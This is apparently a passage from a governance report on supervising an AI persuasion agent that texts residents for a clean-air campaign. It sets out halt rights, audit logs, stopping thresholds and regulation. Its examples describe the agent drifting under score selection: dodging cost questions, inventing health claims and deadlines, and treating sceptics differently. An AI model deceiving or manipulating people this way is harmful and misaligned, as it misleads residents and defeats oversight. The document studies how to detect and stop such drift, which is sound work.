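An audit protects residents only if someone acts on it. In the clean-air group, the person who learns that the agent has stopped answering questions about cost may be the same manager who chose the winning script and reports its score to donors. The group should therefore decide before launch who can stop the agent and on what evidence, because by week five a rising score will make any pause seem hard to justify.

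### Who owns the goal and who can halt the agent

According to Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Risk Governance* (2025), the safety and security chapter of the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI models calls for developers to assign responsibility for oversight, ownership, support and monitoring, and assurance. A small organisation can divide the work similarly.

| Person | Decides | May not |
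|---|---|---|
| Director | The advocacy goal and the objective | Restart the agent after a shutdown |
| Campaign manager | Scripts and contact lists | Change the objective, the briefing or the stopping plan |
| Auditor | Which conversations to sample and how to label them | Choose scripts |
| Trustee with no part in the campaign | Whether to halt and restart | Hold a target for support or donations |
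| Outside reviewer | Whether the others followed the plan | Work for the group or its vendor |

A group of three will have to combine some of these roles, but the manager and the trustee should always be different people. Groups in two towns could each provide a trustee for the other.

Anyone in the group should be able to pause the agent, but only the trustee should be able to restart it. The agent has about 58 conversations a week, so a mistaken three-day pause delays about 25 conversations, which the group can hold later. If a third of the agent's conversations contain a false promise, leaving it running for those three days misleads about eight residents, and their false beliefs are hard to correct.

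Large developers don't always separate the power to halt a system from responsibility for its results. Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), a group of senior staff recommends safeguards, the company's leadership accepts or rejects the recommendation, and a board committee oversees the decision. Leaders who are responsible for results can still halt a system. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) mentions holding back GPT-6.1 Astra to allow more time to meet safety standards. Google DeepMind's manipulation experiments, run by Akbulut and colleagues, had a somewhat more independent check because independent academics chaired the internal ethics committee that oversaw them.

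### What to log

The log should let a stranger reconstruct any week of the campaign. It should include the dated goal and objective, every version of the model, instructions and briefing, the contact lists with their random assignments, and each conversation with its score. It should also record the scripts the group rejected, the reason for each choice and who made it. Without the rejected scripts, a reviewer can't tell whether the group was selecting for evasive answers.

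Such a log contains sensitive material. The West Virginia campaign receives every chat with a summary and a score, and Marty Santalucia of Vector Political told CBS News that 10–20% of people who reply stay for at least an hour. Some of them tell the agent things they wouldn't want a campaign manager to read. The clean-air group can store names separately from transcripts, give the auditor transcripts without names, and delete the conversations after the final survey. It should tell residents in the opening text that people may read their messages.

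### A stopping plan for the clean-air group

The plan has three levels. At *watch*, the auditor doubles the sample and the manager introduces no new scripts. At *roll back*, the manager has a day to restore the last script, model version and contact rule that passed an audit. At *shut down*, the agent stops, and anyone who texts it gets a fixed reply with a person's name and phone number.

| Signal | Watch | Roll back | Shut down |
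|---|---|---|---|
| Messages with a false claim or listed tactic | Above the four-week alarm limit | Above the weekly alarm limit | Above the weekly limit again after a rollback |
| Invented deadline, threat or health claim | – | One confirmed case | Another case after a rollback |
| Residents who asked about cost and got a figure, per week | Below 85% | Below 75% | Below 75% again after a rollback |
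| Gap between intended audience and residents in conversation | Above 15% | Above 30% | – |
| Support among texted residents, compared with the holdout | At least 1.5 points lower | – | At least 3 points lower |

These thresholds are a starting point, based on how much data the group will have. About 30 residents a week ask about cost. If the agent normally answers 90% of them, chance alone will push the weekly rate below 85% about one week in six, which is acceptable because watching takes little effort. Chance will push it below 75% less than one week in a hundred. If the true rate fell to 56%, as in the audit example, the rollback rule would trigger in the first week about 98% of the time.

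The survey is a much weaker safeguard. With 2,220 answers from each half of the town, the standard error of the difference is about 1.5 points. If the texts reduce support for the group by 3 points, the survey result has only a 50% chance of triggering the shutdown rule and an 84% chance of triggering the watch rule. If the texts have no effect, the result still has a 16% chance of triggering the watch rule. If the result falls between the two limits, the group should pause new contacts and survey more people. The result also comes weeks after the messages went out, so the group can't rely on it to stop a fault early.

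A single invented health claim triggers a rollback. Random samples often miss rare faults, so an auditor who finds one should assume there are others.

A supplier may have withdrawn the older model by the time the group needs to roll back, so the group should keep a plain script that volunteers can use without the agent. The plan should also name a date on which the agent stops unless the trustee renews permission.

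During the campaign, the group may tighten a threshold but not loosen it. If the group raised a limit that the agent had just exceeded, it would knowingly allow the drift, and that would be misuse.

### Tracing a fault to its source

After a rollback, the group needs to know what went wrong, or the fault will return. Suppose the agent starts promising to halve asthma admissions in week three, the same week that the supplier updated the model and the group adopted a new script. The auditor takes 100 recorded questions about health and puts each one to all four combinations of old and new model with old and new script. The table gives invented results.

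| Answers containing the false promise | Old script | New script |
|---|---|---|
| Old model | 1 of 100 | 2 of 100 |
| New model | 9 of 100 | 31 of 100 |

The new script alone adds 1 percentage point and the new model alone adds 8, but together they add 30. Most of the increase therefore comes from the combination, and testing either change alone would have missed that effect. Restoring the old script under the new model would still leave the promise in 9% of answers.

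If the replayed answers are no worse than before, the model and script are probably not to blame, and the group should look at whom it is reaching. If faults have become more common overall but not within any segment, the audience has changed. The group can then compare the people it chose with the people it reached. If the contact list matches the plan but the people in the conversations don't, the cause lies in delivery or in who replies. For advertisements, running a neutral ad alongside helps to separate the effect of the message from that of the platform.

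The group should check the measure even when it has found another cause. It can compare the scores of the residents it randomly assigned to each script. If the script with the false promise scored higher, the Friday comparison rewarded the fault, and deleting one sentence won't prevent the next fault. The group could bar any script with a confirmed false health claim from winning.

### When to tell people who were misled

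Participants in the DeepMind experiments received a debriefing with a video, written information and a compulsory comprehension quiz. A campaign that misleads people has no such procedure unless its organisers write one.

The clean-air group should contact residents whenever the agent gave them a false claim that could affect a decision, without waiting to find the cause. If the council's consultation closes in ten days, a correction sent in a fortnight will be nearly useless. Everyone who received the claim should get the correction, because most of them won't know it was false. A person should write the correction, and it should state what the agent said, what is true, and how to withdraw a signature or reclaim a donation. It shouldn't contain a new argument for the restriction. Residents who have opted out of texts can get a letter.

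Other faults need different remedies. If the agent avoided a question about cost, the group can send the figure. If the agent neglected older residents, the group can write to them, though they have no false belief to correct. The group should leave residents' signatures out of the total it gives the council until they have had time to respond to a correction. It should also log the date of the correction, which will affect later surveys.

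A correction may make people trust the group a little less, which is a reason to settle the rule before anyone knows how embarrassing the first case will be.

### The EU's ban on manipulative AI

If the town were in the EU, the AI Act would apply to the group as well as its vendor, because Article 5 covers the use of an AI system as well as its sale. Bundesnetzagentur's *Prohibited practices*, guidance from a German regulator, lists four conditions for the ban on harmful manipulation, all of which must be met:

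- someone sells, supplies or uses an AI system
- the system deploys subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques
- the objective or the effect is to materially distort people's behaviour
- this causes significant harm, or is reasonably likely to

The words "or the effect" matter for drift because they cover distortion nobody planned. Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act* concludes that the ban applies even when nobody intended to manipulate, although the word "purposefully" seems to suggest otherwise.

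The last condition would exclude most of the faults described so far. A resident who supports the restriction because of a false asthma figure has been deceived, but a regulator would struggle to call the result significant harm. An agent that avoids the subject of cost might not even meet the second condition, because everything it says is true. A frightened parent who gives away her rent money would have a much stronger case. A separate ban covers exploiting vulnerabilities due to age, disability, or social or economic situation. It could apply to an agent that learned to pursue confused elderly donors, although loneliness alone might not qualify.

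A violation is also hard to prove because, under the text published by artificialintelligenceact.eu, the technique must lead people to a decision they would not otherwise have taken. A holdout can show this on average, but not for a particular resident. An owner who never runs one avoids creating evidence that could be used against it, so careless owners have little legal reason to measure their systems' effects.

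National authorities enforce the ban with fines of up to €35 million or 7% of a company's worldwide turnover. Fines this large may deter vendors, but they don't make a small, widespread harm easier to detect.

### The code of practice for general-purpose models

According to the European Commission, the code's safety and security chapter applies only to the few companies that provide the most advanced models. Signing the code is voluntary, but the legal obligations behind it are binding, and the Commission enforces them. Under measure 4.2, signatories decide whether to develop, release or use a model based on whether its systemic risks, which include harmful manipulation, are acceptable.

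This could lead a developer to test a model for manipulation before a vendor uses it. But the developer doesn't know that the clean-air group will choose scripts by support score, so it can't test for the drift this will cause. A vendor that only builds a text agent on someone else's model would normally have no duties under this chapter.

### Political advertising rules, archives and researchers' access

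The EU's political advertising law, Regulation (EU) 2024/900, has applied in full since October 2025. It covers messages designed to influence a vote or a legislative or regulatory process, including local ones, so a paid campaign for a vehicle restriction could fall under it. Political advertisements must carry a label and a notice of who paid for them. Online, an advertiser or platform may use personal data to target or deliver these advertisements only if the person supplied the data and explicitly agreed to this use. The regulation forbids profiling based on sensitive data such as political opinions or health. Data protection authorities enforce these targeting rules.

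The regulation's restrictions also cover delivery algorithms, so they limit some drift whatever the advertiser intends. The regulation doesn't require anyone to measure how an advertisement affects its audience.

Google and Meta responded by ending political advertising in the EU in autumn 2025. Meta also stopped running ads about social issues, so the clean-air group would probably be unable to advertise on Facebook and Instagram. It would have more reason to rely on text messages, which leave much less for outsiders to inspect.

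In the EU, the Digital Services Act requires the largest platforms to keep a public archive of their advertisements, including who paid, the main targeting criteria and how many people each one reached. It also lets approved researchers request internal data to study systemic risks. The archive can show that an advertisement reached mostly men or repeated a false claim, but not whether the delivery algorithm or the advertiser's own list caused the skew, or whether anyone changed their mind. Outsiders have had to run their own paired advertisements to isolate the algorithm's effect, as in the tests of Meta's variance reduction system.

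### Telling voters they are texting with AI

Most US states don't require campaigns to tell voters when they are texting with AI, according to CBS News. California's 2018 bot law prohibits using a bot online to mislead people about its artificial identity in order to deceive them and influence their vote. Campaigns that disclose the bot aren't liable under the law. The law defines "online" in terms of public-facing websites and applications, so it's unclear whether it covers ordinary text messages.

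The wording of a disclosure can matter as much as whether there is one. In a demonstration by the vendor Convos, the first text came from "an Agent from the Trump 2024 team", which a voter could easily take to mean a person. In another, CBS News asked whether it was texting with a campaign worker, and the agent replied that it was a digital assistant. The West Virginia campaign says it tells voters at the start that they are dealing with AI.

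Telling people that they are talking to AI is worth requiring, but it doesn't remove the influence. In an experiment published in *Nature*, participants knew they were talking to AI, and chatbots arguing for Kamala Harris on policy still moved Trump supporters nearly 4 points towards her on a 100-point scale. A resident also can't learn from a label what measure the agent is trying to raise, or that her score will decide whether the campaign contacts her again.

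### How AI developers treat persuasion

OpenAI's first Preparedness Framework tracked persuasion alongside cybersecurity, weapons and model autonomy. The April 2025 version dropped persuasion. To be tracked, a capability must now create a risk of severe harm that is plausible, measurable, new, and either immediate or impossible to remedy. "Severe" means thousands of people killed or gravely injured, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage. The framework says that persuasion doesn't fit the criteria, without going through them one by one. Harm from slow changes in public opinion would be particularly hard to classify as immediate or irreversible.

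OpenAI said it would deal with persuasion through its rules for model behaviour, its ban on political campaigning and its investigations of misuse. Shyam Krishna of RAND Europe told Fortune (2025) that the company might now be treating persuasion as a societal and regulatory issue. In the blog post *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, thezvi accepts that society has to respond to many aspects of persuasion, but argues that this doesn't excuse OpenAI. Thezvi points out that the old framework's highest level described a model able to convince almost anyone to act against their own interests. A capability that strong could plausibly contribute to the severe harms OpenAI still tracks.

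Legal obligations have since brought the subject back. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, written to meet EU and Californian requirements, lists harmful manipulation as one of four systemic risks. It sets three capability tiers for each of the others but none for manipulation, and describes its approach to manipulation as exploratory. OpenAI argues that monitoring after release often suits this risk better than testing beforehand. That is reasonable for influence operations, which depend on how people use a model, but the experiments on persuasion and manipulation show that developers can also measure a good deal before release.

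Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) does set a threshold, although it too is exploratory. A model reaches it if its manipulative abilities could "systematically and substantially change beliefs and behavior" in identified high-stakes settings, and this could reasonably be expected to cause additional harm on a severe scale. The framework gives no figure for "substantially". The company can widely release a model that reaches the threshold only after writing a safety case and finding the remaining risk acceptable. The company also aims to inform governments if the model poses a serious, unmitigated risk to public safety.

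The April 2026 version added a lower level of capability for some risks, but not for manipulation. It classes manipulation as misuse, or harm by "threat actors". A well-meaning charity whose agent drifts isn't a threat actor, so the threshold isn't designed for that case. A commentary, *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, calls the framework's governance section thin and criticises the reliance on internal judgement. The governance section is one paragraph long and doesn't name the body that makes the decision.

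In December 2025, Anthropic published a compliance framework that includes harmful manipulation. It kept its better-known Responsible Scaling Policy as a separate, voluntary document.

### Usage policies

Developers' usage policies affect the clean-air group more directly. OpenAI's *Political Campaigning Restrictions* prohibits using the company's services to produce campaign messages at scale, run public-facing campaign chatbots or decide which voter gets which message. It also bans individualised messages for distribution, even if a person reviews each one. Staff may use the tools for internal briefings, data analysis and speeches that a person will deliver. The policy defines campaigning in terms of candidates, parties and ballot measures, but also bans lobbying, so using a text agent to promote a council restriction would be risky. In October 2026, shortly before the US midterms, OpenAI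 confirmed the ban on scaled campaign messages in *Election information and safeguards in 2026* (2026).

Anthropic narrowed a ban after users complained that it blocked policy research, civic education and political writing. The newer rule prohibits deceptive or disruptive uses and the targeting of voters and campaigns.

A developer can cut off a customer much faster than a court can, and it may see the conversations that pass through its servers. But it usually can't see the group's objective or its holdout results. If a vendor runs an openly available model on its own computers, the developer sees nothing.

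### Rules based on harm and rules based on method

A rule based on harm applies when a system harmed people or was likely to. It leaves ordinary persuasion alone, including emotional appeals, and can cover techniques that nobody has thought of yet. This makes it suitable for heavy penalties, especially in politics, where it would be dangerous to let a regulator decide which arguments are acceptable.

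The harm from persuasion can be small for each person and large in total. If an agent's evasions cost each of 5,000 drivers £20, they lose £100,000 together, but no driver suffers significant harm. The AI Act also mentions harm to groups, which may give regulators a way to add up such losses. Even then, regulators have to show that the agent caused the losses, and by that time people have already paid.

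A rule based on method concerns how the system tried to persuade. Akbulut and colleagues argue that evaluations before release have to examine the process, because a developer can observe what a model does before anyone can know the results. Such a rule also covers attempts that fail, and an auditor can apply it to a transcript on the day of the conversation.

People disagree about what counts as manipulation, which weakens a rule against it. In the same research, experts agreed with the automatic judge only slightly more often than chance on difficult messages, and the number of manipulative tactics was a poor guide to the model's influence. A broad rule could ban a sincere appeal to parents' worries, while a precise list of banned tactics leaves gaps that a system optimised to raise its score may exploit.

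The EU's ban requires both a prohibited method and significant harm, which protects legitimate speech but allows a good deal of manipulation. OpenAI's campaigning rule requires neither, so it prohibits an accurate, balanced text agent as well as a dishonest one. This makes the rule easier to enforce but also restricts honest campaigns.

For the clean-air group, a rule based on method is better. The group can define the tactics in advance with examples, and a mistaken finding would mean a few days' pause. A public authority that can impose large fines needs stronger evidence, so it makes sense for the law to require evidence of harm. But an owner that uses the legal limit as its own standard will miss most drift.

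### What outsiders cannot see

Outside bodies see some parts of a persuasion system much better than others.

| Record | Owner or vendor | AI developer | Public |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advertisements on large platforms | Yes | No | Yes, where the platform keeps an archive |
| Text conversations | Yes | Possibly, if it hosts the model | Only if a recipient shares them |
| Scripts tested and dropped | Yes | Rarely | No |
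| Training reward or rule for choosing scripts | Yes | Only for its own training | No |
| Effect compared with a holdout | If someone measured it | No | Only if the owner publishes it |

A regulator that opens a case can demand many of these records, but it first needs a reason to open one. A resident sees only her own conversation, which may be accurate and polite. She can't tell that the agent answers supporters' questions about cost but avoids the same questions from sceptics, or that the group dropped a more candid script because it scored 3 points lower.

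Journalists and researchers can learn something about the agent by asking residents for copies of their conversations or by texting it themselves. Residents who volunteer their chats won't be typical, but test conversations can follow a fixed plan. A researcher could send the same question about penalty notices from 50 phones, posing as a keen cyclist on half and a van owner on the rest, and compare the answers. A clear difference would show that the agent treats the two kinds of resident differently, but not whether someone designed it to or the behaviour developed as the group selected for higher scores.

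To settle that, someone has to see the objective and the history of script choices. The clean-air group could give its outside reviewer a dated copy of both every week, along with the stopping plan. The reviewer could then check whether the group had changed a threshold after seeing the results, and the group wouldn't have to publish residents' conversations.
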